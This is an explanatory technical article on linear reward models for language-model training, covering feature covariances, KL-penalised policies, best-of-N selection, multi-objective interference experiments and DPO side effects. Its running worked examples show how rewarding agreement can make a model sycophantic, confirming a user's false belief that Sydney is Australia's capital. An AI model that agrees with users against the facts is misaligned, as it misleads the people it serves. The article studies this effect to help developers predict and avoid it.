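# Linear reward models over the features of AI outputs: how rewarding one behaviour raises or lowers others

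## What it means to describe an output by features and reward it by a weighted sum

A linear reward model grades an AI system's output by measuring several properties of the output, multiplying each measurement by a fixed weight, and adding up the results. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce outputs that score well. This training can also change behaviours the developers did not mean to change. For example, a model that learns to write answers people like may also come to write longer answers, or to agree more readily with whatever the user believes. A weighted sum is about the simplest description of a reward that lets us calculate such side effects in advance, and it is precise enough to be proved wrong by measurement.

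A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It therefore assigns a probability to every complete output y that could follow a prompt x. This distribution over outputs, written π(y | x), is the model's *policy*. The *base policy*, π₀, is the policy before the training step in question.

A *feature* is a measurable property of an output, given as a number. Whether an answer is correct can be a feature, and so can its length in words. The list of feature values for output y to prompt x is the *feature vector*, φ(x, y). The prompt has to be in the notation because the words "Yes, that is right" are true after one question and false after another. The *weight vector*, w, lists how much the reward pays for each feature, and the *linear reward* is the weighted sum:

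r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_kφ_k(x, y)

Suppose a user is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks a model to confirm it. Answer A is "No. The capital of Australia is Canberra, and not Sydney." Answer B is "Yes, you are right: Sydney is the capital of Australia, and it has a famous harbour and an opera house." The reward adds 2 points for correctness, 1 for agreeing with the user and 0.2 for every ten words.

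| Feature (invented) | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 or 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement (0 or 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Length (tens of words) | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward | | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The true answer, A, gets the higher reward. If the weight on agreement rises from 1 to 2, B's reward rises to 2.4 while A's stays at 2.2, so the false answer now gets the higher reward. The weights determine how much of one feature makes up for the loss of another. At the original weights, agreeing with the user adds half as much reward as being correct, and as much as fifty extra words.

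The main assumption in a linear reward model is that a short list of features is enough, since any reward can be written as a weighted sum if the list is long enough. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) write a person's valuation of a whole course of behaviour as a weighted sum of feature strengths, and note that an ordinary reward function is the special case in which every transition from one state to the next is its own feature. Similarly, if each possible text output has its own feature, equal to 1 for that output and 0 for all others, any reward is a weighted sum. But that model would have as many weights as there are outputs, so knowing the rewards of some outputs would not help predict the rewards of others.

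### How a reward changes a model

The best-known use of rewards in language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, outlines the procedure. The model generates many answers to a set of prompts, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make the tokens of good answers more likely. The reward model is usually itself a language model that developers have fine-tuned on people's preferences between texts. Developers don't specify w and φ for it, so a linear reward is an approximation to its scores, whereas a marking rubric that adds up points for each criterion is exactly a linear reward.

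Training hard on a reward is risky, because the reward only stands in for what people want. The RLHF Book warns of over-optimisation for this reason and calls for regularisation, meaning some restraint on how far training may go. The usual restraint is a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With the penalty, training looks for the policy that maximises

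E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

Here E_π stands for the average over outputs drawn from π. The KL divergence is zero while the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy puts probability on outputs that the base policy seldom gave. The number β is the *optimisation strength*: the larger it is, the cheaper it becomes to leave the base policy. (Many papers use the letter β for the penalty's own coefficient, which turns the scale upside down.)

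Suppose the base policy gives the invented answers A and B half the time each. Moving to 70% A raises the average reward by 0.16, since each percentage point shifted from B to A adds 0.008. The KL divergence from the base policy is then about 0.08, so at β = 1 the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. Moving to 95% A raises the average reward by 0.36 over the base policy, but the divergence is about 0.49, so at β = 1 this is worse than not moving at all. At β = 5 the penalty for the same divergence is only 0.10, so moving to 95% A gives a clear net gain.

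*Best-of-N* selection has a similar effect without any training. The system draws N outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. In the invented case, best-of-2 returns answer B only when both draws are B, so the user sees A 75% of the time; with four draws the figure is about 94%. Raising N therefore has much the same effect as raising β. But best-of-N uses only the ranking of the outputs, so doubling every weight changes nothing, whereas under a KL penalty it has the same effect as doubling β.

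Turner and Tadepalli (2022) caution, in a footnote to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, against saying that a model trained in this way "wants" reward. In the common training methods, reward supplies the gradients that modify the network, and nothing guarantees that the finished network pursues reward in situations unlike those of its training. A weight of 1 on agreement therefore describes the training signal, and its effect on the model's behaviour has to be established separately.

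People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either, and the *Bradley-Terry model* connects such comparisons to rewards. It gives the chance that a person prefers output y₁ to output y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. Under the original weights, the rewards of the two invented answers differ by 0.8 in A's favour, so A wins 69% of comparisons. With the heavier weight on agreement, the difference is −0.2 and A wins 45%. For a linear reward, the difference equals w · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)], so a property that two answers share to the same degree has no effect on the probability. Developers use this formula to estimate the weights from recorded choices.

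### Where the weighted sum comes from

The idea predates language models and most of machine learning. In the 1970s, decision analysts wanted to help governments choose between options such as power station sites that differed in cost, safety and harm to wildlife. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) sets out the theory they used, called multi-attribute utility. Each objective gets a measurable attribute, such as the number of fish killed, and a utility function turns the whole list of attributes into one number. Analysts then rank the options by their average utility. The function also shows how much of one attribute a person would give up for a given amount of another.

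A utility function could in principle have any shape. Keeney states conditions under which it must be simple. The trade-off between two attributes should not depend on the levels of the rest, and a person's attitude to gambles on one attribute should not depend on the others either. With three or more attributes, suitable conditions of this kind leave two possibilities: a product form, or the additive form

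u(x₁, …, x_n) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + k_nu_n(x_n)

The additive form is guaranteed only if we also assume that the person cares about the odds on each attribute separately, and not about which levels occur together. Such a person would be indifferent between two coin flips, where one gives either a correct short answer or a wrong long one, and the other gives either a correct long answer or a wrong short one. This is a strong assumption, and many reasonable people have preferences that violate it.

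The weighted sum entered machine learning through *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used a linear approximation of the reward to handle problems with too many states to list. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, illustrates the motive with a car. Instead of recording where the car is at every instant, one can store its average speed as a feature and look for the weight that best fits the driving. Ng and Russell also identified a lasting problem, which is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains all behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

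Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the step that matters most for what follows. Their example was motorway driving. A driver balances a safe following distance against reasonable speed, keeps clear of the kerb and of pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but did not believe they could write down the weights. They assumed that the expert's reward was w · φ(s) for known features φ of the state s and unknown weights w. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ, and because the weights are constants they come out of the average:

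E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(s_t)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(s_t)] = w · μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature that the policy produces. When the reward is linear, these expectations determine how good the policy is. A learner whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's will earn within ε of the expert's reward for every weight vector of the permitted size, so it can match the expert this closely without learning the true weights. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is only roughly linear, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation.

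Abbeel and Ng note that features of a state and an action together work just as well, and Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the linear reward in that form. Among the applications they describe is a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features. Replace the state by a prompt and the action by a complete output, and the sum over time shrinks to a single step:

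E_π[r(x, y)] = w · E_π[φ(x, y)]

If two policies have the same average correctness, agreement and length, a linear reward on those features gives them the same average score, even if their texts are very different.

In an example from Keeney, one project is certain to kill half the fish in a stream, and another has an even chance of killing all of them or none. The expected loss is the same, but Keeney expects most people to prefer the certain loss. A reward linear in the number of dead fish gives both projects the same expected reward. Adding a feature that equals 1 when the whole stock dies, with a negative weight, makes the sum rank the projects as most people would. Average feature values are enough to rank options only when the features cover everything people care about, including nonlinear and all-or-nothing effects.

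### Two meanings of "feature"

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use "feature" in a different sense. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden activations. A feature in this sense is a coordinate or direction in the space of those activations, ideally one that responds to a recognisable concept. Lang and Forré mention sparse autoencoders, which map a model's internal representations to features people can interpret, and suggest that such tools might one day help translate between a model's concepts and a human evaluator's.

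The φ in w · φ holds only measurable properties of the output, scored by a person, a program or another model. These properties can differ from what the network represents internally. An internal direction may track whether the user sounds confident while the answer contradicts the user, and a person can count the words of an answer without looking inside the network. An activation can help predict a score, but someone still has to check the prediction against the output. Scores can also be wrong, for example when a person marking a long proof has no reliable way to tell whether it is correct.

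### Correctness, agreement and length

An invented example with three features is enough to work out most of the theory by hand. The features are correctness, agreement with the user and length, in that order. For every prompt, we *standardise* each feature by subtracting its average over the base policy's outputs and dividing by the standard deviation, which is the typical distance from that average. A correctness of 0 then means average for that prompt, and 1 means one standard deviation above average.

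The *feature covariance matrix*, Σ, records how the features vary together among the outputs that the policy gives to the same prompt. The entry for features i and j is the average product of their deviations from their means. With standardised features each entry is simply a correlation, between −1 and 1. The invented values are

Σ = [[1, −0.3, 0.2], [−0.3, 1, 0.1], [0.2, 0.1, 1]]

or, with the rows and columns labelled:

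| | Correctness | Agreement | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Agreement | −0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Length | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are the features' variances, which are all 1 because the features are standardised. The −0.3 in the first row means that more correct answers to a prompt tend to agree with the user less. On a linear estimate, an answer one standard deviation above average in correctness is 0.3 standard deviations below average in agreement. This would make sense for prompts in which users often state a mistaken belief. If users were mostly right, the correlation would probably be positive. The 0.2 means that more correct answers tend to be somewhat longer, and the 0.1 means that answers that agree more with the user tend to be very slightly longer. The entries below the diagonal repeat those above it because the correlation between two features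 is the same in either order.

The relevant variation is among answers to the same prompt, because training with a reward makes some answers to a prompt more likely at the expense of other answers to that prompt. Variation across prompts can show a different pattern. Hard questions may draw answers that are both long and often wrong, so length goes with error across many questions, even if the longer answers to each question are better.

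Σ describes only the base policy, and the weight vector w describes only the reward. Suppose a developer sets w = (0, 1, 0), so that only agreement is rewarded, and trains the model on this reward. Agreement should rise. The reward has no term for correctness or length, but the model can raise agreement only by giving some whole answers more often and others less often. Each of those answers also has a correctness and a length, so the averages of those features may change too.

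## How rewarding one feature changes the others

To work out how rewarding only agreement affects correctness and length, we need to know which policy the training leads to. With a KL penalty, we can derive that policy exactly, at least for a model that can freely adjust the probability of every output.

### The policy that training aims at

For each prompt, the policy that maximises E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀) is

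π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = E_π₀[exp(β r(x, y))]

The new policy multiplies the old probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To check that this is the maximum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = (1/β) · [log(π_β(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + log Z(x)], and put this in place of r in the quantity that training maximises. The terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

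(1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_β)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best choice is π = π_β.

The two invented answers about Sydney started at 50% each, with rewards of 2.2 for the true answer A and 1.4 for the false answer B. At β = 1, A's factor is exp(2.2 − 1.4) ≈ 2.23 times B's, so A's probability rises to 69%. At β = 5, it rises to 98%. Only the difference in reward matters. Adding 10 points to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor also appears in Z and cancels.

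### The change in a behaviour is a covariance

Let g(x, y) be any behaviour we can measure, whether or not the reward pays for it. Its average under the new policy is E_π₀[g · exp(βr)] / Z. Subtracting its average under the base policy gives

E_π_β[g] − E_π₀[g] = Cov_π₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. So training raises a behaviour if the base policy's answers to the prompt tend to have a larger exp(βr) when they show more of that behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this identity for any bounded g and any positive β in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Everything on the right-hand side refers to the base policy, so a developer could in principle sample some answers before training, score them, and calculate the side effects.

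For small β, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1. The change is then approximately

β · Cov_π₀(g, r)

with an error of order β². In the Sydney example, let g be correctness, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. Its covariance with the reward is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, so at β = 1 the approximation puts A at 70%, against an exact 69%. At β = 5 it puts A at an impossible 150%, so it is only good for small steps.

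If g is a yes-or-no property, the covariance is easy to estimate. If a share p of the base policy's answers has the property, the change is approximately β · p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between answers with the property and answers without it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the answers have the property, 0.09 when one in ten does, and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. Weak training will therefore hardly change a behaviour that the model almost never or almost always shows, even if answers that show it get higher rewards.

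Now let the reward be linear, and let g be one of its features, φ_i. Because the weights are constants, they come out of the covariance:

Cov(φ_i, r) = w₁Cov(φ_i, φ₁) + w₂Cov(φ_i, φ₂) + … + w_kCov(φ_i, φ_k)

This is row i of the feature covariance matrix multiplied by the weight vector. Taking all the features together,

change in average φ ≈ βΣw

The developer sets the weights, but Σ depends on the base policy, so the same reward can have different side effects on two models.

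### Correctness, agreement and length again

The table shows each reward's effect for the invented Σ, in standard deviations per unit of β. The effects are proportional to β, so at β = 0.1 each change is a tenth of the figure shown.

| Weights on (correctness, agreement, length), invented | Change in correctness | Change in agreement | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
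| (0, 1, 0) | −0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | −0.04 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| (1.17, 0.38, −0.27) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding only correctness lowers agreement by 0.3 and lengthens the answers slightly. Rewarding only agreement lowers correctness by 0.3. Correctness and agreement therefore *undermine* each other, since a reward for either one lowers the other. Correctness and length *reinforce* each other, since a reward for either one raises the other. The effect is the same in both directions because Σ is symmetric. This can be tested with weak training on standardised features. If a unit of reward for one feature raises a second by some amount, a unit of reward for the second should raise the first by the same amount.

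The reward (0.2, 0.8, 0) gives correctness a positive weight but still lowers it. The weight on correctness contributes +0.2, but the weight on agreement contributes 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.24. With no weight on length, correctness falls whenever its weight is less than 30% of the weight on agreement. The developer might not notice this from a graph of the total reward, which still goes up during training. To first order, the average reward changes by β times the variance of the reward, which cannot be negative and is 0.58 here.

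Suppose the developer wants correctness to rise by 1 and the other two features to stay where they are. The weights must then satisfy Σw = (1, 0, 0), which gives w ≈ (1.17, 0.38, −0.27). The weight on agreement is positive because rewarding correctness alone would lower agreement, and the weight on length is negative. For small β, the KL divergence from the base policy is about β²/2 times the variance of the reward. That variance is 1 for the reward on correctness alone and 1.17 for the corrected reward, so holding the other two features constant requires 17% more divergence for the same gain in correctness.

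The method also predicts changes in behaviours that the reward doesn't include. If the developer also counts apologies, they need only one more row of covariances, between the number of apologies and each rewarded feature. The predicted change in apologies is β times the sum of each feature's weight times its covariance with the number of apologies.

### Best-of-N selection

Drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward also favours features that tend to accompany high reward, but the selection depends only on how the answers rank. The reward quantile U(x, y) is the probability that a fresh answer from the base policy scores no higher than y. The best answer has U = 1 and the median answer has U = 0.5. Answer y wins if one of the N draws is y and the other N − 1 score no higher. If no two answers tie, selection therefore multiplies the base probability of y by N · U^(N−1).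 With N = 4, an answer near the top becomes about four times as likely, while a median answer becomes half as likely.

The change in any behaviour g is then

N · Cov_π₀(g, U^(N−1))

Shapira and colleagues also give this form, which describes the selection exactly, whereas real training only approximates the exponential formula. Breaking ties at random spreads the quantiles of tied answers evenly over the range they share. In the Sydney example with four draws, the average of U³ is about 0.469 for answer A and 0.031 for answer B. The covariance of U³ with correctness is 0.25 × 0.4375, and four times that is 0.4375. This raises A from 50% to about 94%, the same figure we got by counting draws.

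Quantiles are not a linear function of the features, so there is no general counterpart to βΣw. There is one if the features follow a joint normal distribution. In that case best-of-N moves the average features by m · Σw / √(w·Σw), where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for N = 4. For w = (0.2, 0.8, 0) the change is about (−0.05, 1.00, 0.16). This is the same direction as under the KL penalty. (With normal features, βΣw is also exact for every β. But a feature that can only be 0 or 1, like correctness, is never normal.)

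### Why the answers must be to the same prompt

All these covariances are for a single prompt. For a set of prompts, we average the within-prompt covariances. Collecting one answer to each of a thousand prompts and correlating the features across those answers can give the wrong sign.

In an invented example, users ask two questions equally often. On the easy one, half the model's answers have 40 words and are right 85% of the time, and half have 60 words and are right 95% of the time. On the hard one, half the answers have 140 words and are right 25% of the time, and half have 160 words and are right 35% of the time. Within each question, the longer answers are right more often, and the covariance of correctness with length, in tens of words, is +0.05. But answers to the hard question are longer and less often right, averaging 150 words and 30% correct, compared with 50 words and 90% for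 the easy one. This difference between the questions contributes −1.5 to the pooled covariance, which is therefore −1.45.

Rewarding length raises correctness on both questions, because training moves probability from the shorter answers to the longer ones within each question. The −1.5 has no effect, because training cannot turn hard questions into easy ones. A developer who relied on the pooled figure would expect the reward to lower correctness.

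Averaging over prompts can also hide opposite effects in different groups of prompts. Suppose the correlation between correctness and agreement is +0.3 on prompts where the user is right and −0.3 on equally common prompts where the user is wrong. The average correlation is zero, and a small reward for agreement leaves average correctness unchanged. But the reward still makes the model less correct when the user is wrong, which is when a correction is most useful. It makes sense to calculate Σ separately for groups of prompts that might differ in this way.

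### Rewards at right angles can still conflict

People often compare two reward directions by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In *reward-lens*, a paper on a software library for examining the insides of reward models, Nadaf (2026) classifies two directions as aligned when the cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal when it is between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict when it is below −0.3.

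The rewards (1, 0, 0), for correctness alone, and (0, 1, 0), for agreement alone, are orthogonal, with a cosine of 0, yet each lowers the other's feature by 0.3 per unit of β. If the correlation between the two features were −0.9 instead of −0.3, each reward would lower the other's feature by 0.9 per unit of β, and the cosine would still be 0. The cosine can also have the opposite sign to the effect. It is about +0.24 between (1, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0), but training on (0.2, 0.8, 0) lowers correctness.

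The covariance of two rewards w and v among the model's answers, v · Σw, determines how applying reward w changes the average of reward v. The cosine between w and v leaves out Σ, so it is sure to have the same sign as the covariance only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The cosine also depends on units. If a developer measures length in words instead of tens of words and divides the weight by ten, every answer gets the same reward as before, but the angles between weight vectors change. Nadaf's directions lie in the space of a reward model's internal activations rather than a space of measurable properties. The same problem applies there, because the covariance of two rewards also depends on how the activations vary from answer to answer.

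### Several rewards at once

Developers often train on a sum of several rewards, for example one for solving a problem and one for keeping the answer short. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied *cross-objective interference*, in which such training improves some objectives and worsens others. Their theory is the first-order result above with each objective's reward as a feature. If the total score is s = λ₁r₁ + … + λ_Mr_M, one small step of training changes objective m by the step size times the within-prompt covariance of r_m with s, averaged over prompts. That covariance is the weighted sum of r_m's covariances with all the objectives, including its own variance. A heavy weight on an easy objective can therefore make this sum negative for a harder one, which then gets worse.

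Lu and Jiang illustrate this with a model that gives only two outputs to a prompt, where objective m favours one and the total score favours the other. At every step, the log-odds of the output with the higher score grow by the step size times the difference in score. Its probability approaches 1, and objective m falls to that output's level. The Sydney answers are an example when the weight on agreement is 2, since the false answer B then scores 2.4 and the true answer A scores 2.2. From an even start, ten steps of β = 1 add 2 to the log-odds of B. The probability of a correct answer drops from 50% to about 12%, even though the reward gives 2 points for correctness. The covariance of correctness with the reward is negative throughout, and it shrinks towards zero as the model's outputs become less varied.

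Unlike these ideal steps, popular training algorithms such as PPO and GRPO *clip* their updates, which limits how much a batch of examples can change the probability of a token. Lu and Jiang prove that if an objective would improve without clipping, it does not get worse with clipping, as long as the steps are small and clipping removes little enough of the update.

For the main experiment, they trained three small Qwen models on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, an instruction-tuned version of the same model, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. These have 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny next to the models behind commercial chatbots. There were only three objectives, each with a score of 0 or 1 from a simple rule:

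- *Accuracy* is 1 if the final answer in the response, which has to be in a box, matches the reference answer.
- *Clarity* is 1 if the response has a boxed answer and visible steps, meaning at least two list items or at least two words like "first" and "then".
- *Conciseness* is 1 if the response is shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

The simplest method, which Lu and Jiang call Linear, gives the three objectives equal weights. It is a linear reward in the sense used here, but its conciseness feature rewards responses for being shorter than an average. That average falls as the model's responses get shorter, so the reward keeps favouring shorter responses.

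These objectives come from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used them to train the larger Qwen3-8B. With GRPO and fixed weights, the model's accuracy was 0.832 when accuracy had half the weight, 0.832 when the three objectives had equal weights, and 0.837 when accuracy had a quarter. These figures show no loss of accuracy from giving it less weight, but they average only the checkpoints that no other checkpoint matched or beat on all three objectives, so they might not reveal a fall late in training.

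### What happened to accuracy

Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone, which shows how rewarding one objective changed the scores on the other two. The table gives the final scores, averaged over three runs.

| Rewarded objective | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 505 |
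| Clarity | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 113 |

(The conciseness score before training is 1 only because there were no earlier responses to compare with.)

Training on accuracy raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89. This is expected, because by definition a response without a boxed answer scores 0 on both. Training on clarity also raised accuracy at first, to 0.42 between steps 20 and 40, but accuracy later fell to 0.13 and responses ended up about a thousand tokens long. Training on conciseness alone produced two-token responses and no correct answers.

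With all three rewards, accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and ended at 0.36, a drop of about 0.14. Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single objective, and accuracy fell by 0.06 from its peak when it was the only reward. More than half of the decline therefore seems to come from combining the rewards. The responses were 113 tokens long, which was probably too short for the model to work out the harder problems.

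Changing the weighting method often did not prevent interference between objectives. Lu and Jiang compared nine existing methods. Five of them work on the rewards: Linear; a Lagrangian method that raises the weight of an objective that falls short of its target; Tchebycheff, which scores a response by its worst shortfall; Dynamic, the adaptive weighting from the 2025 work; and PAMA. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, combine the gradients of the separate objectives. Lu and Jiang count an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another objective improves. They tested these nine methods and one of their own on three models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that declined each time. Eighteen of these runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and on Qwen3-1.7B-Base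 only Linear showed interference. PAMA mostly avoided a large decline because it learned little. The same experiment with clipped GRPO updates produced interference in 21 of 30 runs, with a similar split between models.

The test set was a fifth of each dataset, or about 100 problems for MATH-500. Single runs are therefore noisy, but the decline also appeared with other models and tasks. Accuracy fell on every model of 7 or 8 billion parameters except Qwen3-8B-Base. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, it fell from 0.67 to 0.51 under Dynamic. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks with rewards for passing tests and for brevity, the pass rate fell from 0.57 to 0.42 while the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Every task included conciseness as an objective, and none had more than three objectives.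 The results are good evidence that rewarding brevity can harm other qualities in fairly small models, but much weaker evidence about combinations of rewards in general.

### Adjusting the weights by covariance

If an objective falls when its covariance with the total score is negative, one remedy is to track the covariances and raise the weight of any objective whose covariance gets too low. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, does this. For each prompt, it calculates the covariance between an objective's reward and a measure of how strongly the update favours each sampled response. It then averages these covariances over the batch and smooths the result over time. If the smoothed value is below a target, COVER raises the objective's weight at a rate that depends on the shortfall. When every covariance is on target, the weights don't change and training continues as with Linear.

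On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the highest target for accuracy, 0.40, reduced accuracy's fall from its peak (0.101 instead of 0.149) and raised final accuracy from 0.36 to 0.44, but conciseness dropped from 0.96 to 0.86. A target of 0.15, which was inside the covariance's usual range, did not help. Targets of 0.20 and above could not be reached, so the method raised the accuracy weight at every step. With the 0.40 target, accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight. Much of the benefit may therefore come just from increasing the weight on accuracy during training. The result was better on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where accuracy fell by 0.04 from its peak instead of 0.20, and COVER had the highest final accuracy of all the methods, 0.65.

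COVER also reduced the fall in the pass rate on programming tasks, from 0.141 to 0.090, but again made outputs longer. It did not help the summaries, which lost nearly half their coverage within ten steps, before the weights had changed much. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, only a low target of 0.10 helped reliably, and higher targets did not reliably prevent a collapse in accuracy. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that the method protects one objective but makes outputs less concise.

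### Did the covariances predict the declines?

The theory would be most useful if a negative covariance predicted a decline, but the evidence for this is mixed. Lu and Jiang's best case is IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. Under Linear, the covariance between helpfulness and the total score was negative on 42% of training prompts, far more than for the other objectives. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below where it started, while the score for following instructions improved by 0.19. However, "helpfulness" here was only a word count capped at 150 words, so it was always likely to clash with conciseness. The average covariance was also slightly positive, about 0.0003, so the first-order formula predicts a tiny rise. The 0.04 decline is also small, given a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs.

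On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for any objective. The covariances were consistent with the overall rise in accuracy from 0.02 to 0.36, but they did not predict that accuracy would reach 0.50 and then fall. For the summaries, coverage collapsed even though only about 2% of prompts had a negative covariance for it.

Lu and Jiang measured the cosines of the angles between the objectives' gradients, a standard test for conflict when one model learns several tasks. This test did no better, because the cosines were mostly non-negative and drifted towards zero during training even though accuracy was falling.

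Lu and Jiang use the shape of the whole optimisation problem to explain why some models do worse and others don't. Training reliably reaches the best total score if the gradient stays large wherever the score is well below its maximum, which is called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. They show that this condition is easier to meet when the model already gives the best response a fair probability. When the condition fails, training may stall near responses that satisfy only the easy objectives. This explanation remains largely untested because some of the quantities involved take too much computation to calculate for a modern language model.

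To explain the declines that the covariance law missed, Lu and Jiang point out that the law describes only one update at a time. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because if every update raises accuracy, a long series of them should too. Averages over a whole run could also hide negative covariances near the end, and the conciseness target changes during training. The derivation also assumes that a model can change its answers to one problem without affecting its answers to others. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that shortens the answer to an easy problem may also remove working that a hard problem needs.

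## How training on one output changes the probability of another

A neural network's outputs share parameters, so training on one answer also changes the probabilities of answers that never appeared in training. The formula βΣw does not include this effect. We can calculate these changes by hand for a simple kind of policy, and the same calculation describes how a neural network changes in one small training step.

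### Outputs with similar features rise together

A *log-linear policy* gives output y a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ(y)), where ψ(y) is a list of features of the output and θ is a list of parameters that training adjusts. The policy's features are written ψ rather than φ because the reward may depend on different features.

Suppose a training step makes output A more likely. The gradient of log π(A), which is the direction in which a small change in θ raises it fastest, is ψ(A) − μ. Here μ is the average of ψ over the policy's outputs. A step of size η adds η(ψ(A) − μ) to θ, and for any output y, log π(y) then changes by approximately

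η (ψ(y) − μ) · (ψ(A) − μ)

This inner product is positive if y and A differ from the average output in similar ways, so a step that makes A more likely also makes y more likely. If they differ from it in opposite ways, y becomes less likely. An equal step on y would change log π(A) by the same amount. The changes in log probability average to zero over the policy's outputs, so some outputs can become more likely only if others become less likely.

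### Preferring one answer to another

Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) in 2023 as a way to train a language model on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model. It takes the reward for which a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, (1/β) · [log(π/π₀) + log Z], and puts it into the Bradley-Terry model. There log Z cancels, and the chance that the preferred answer y⁺ beats the rejected answer y⁻ is the logistic function of

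(1/β) · [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))]

DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, so every step widens the gap between log π(y⁺) and log π(y⁻). Both probabilities can fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls by a larger factor. In a log-linear policy, μ also cancels, and each step moves θ in the direction ψ(y⁺) − ψ(y⁻).

In the invented example of the user who wants to hear that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the policy has four possible answers, each with a probability of 25%. The first feature is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second is length: 1 for long, 0 for medium and −1 for short. Both features average zero, so μ = (0, 0). Someone prefers answer A to answer B because A is more concise. The table splits the resulting training step into a push up on A and a push down on B.

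| Answer (invented) | ψ | Change from raising A | Change from lowering B | Total change in log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true, medium | (1, 0) | +η | −η | 0 |
| B: true, long | (1, 1) | +η | −2η | −η |
| C: false, medium | (−1, 0) | −η | +η | 0 |
| D: false, short | (−1, −1) | −η | +2η | +η |

The preferred answer, A, becomes no more likely, because it resembles B, and making B less likely also lowers A enough to cancel the increase. The answer that gains most is D, which was not in the comparison and might be just the word "Yes". A and B are equally true, so the comparison carries no information about truth, and the policy learns only to give shorter answers.

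A's probability stays unchanged only for the first small step. After that, D's rising probability lowers the probability of every other output. After steps that add up to η = 1, A has fallen from 25% to 20% and B to 7%, while D has risen to 53%. When the steps add up to η = 3, A is twenty times as likely as B, so the policy has learned the preference very well. But A's probability is below 5%, and the policy gives the false answer D 91% of the time.

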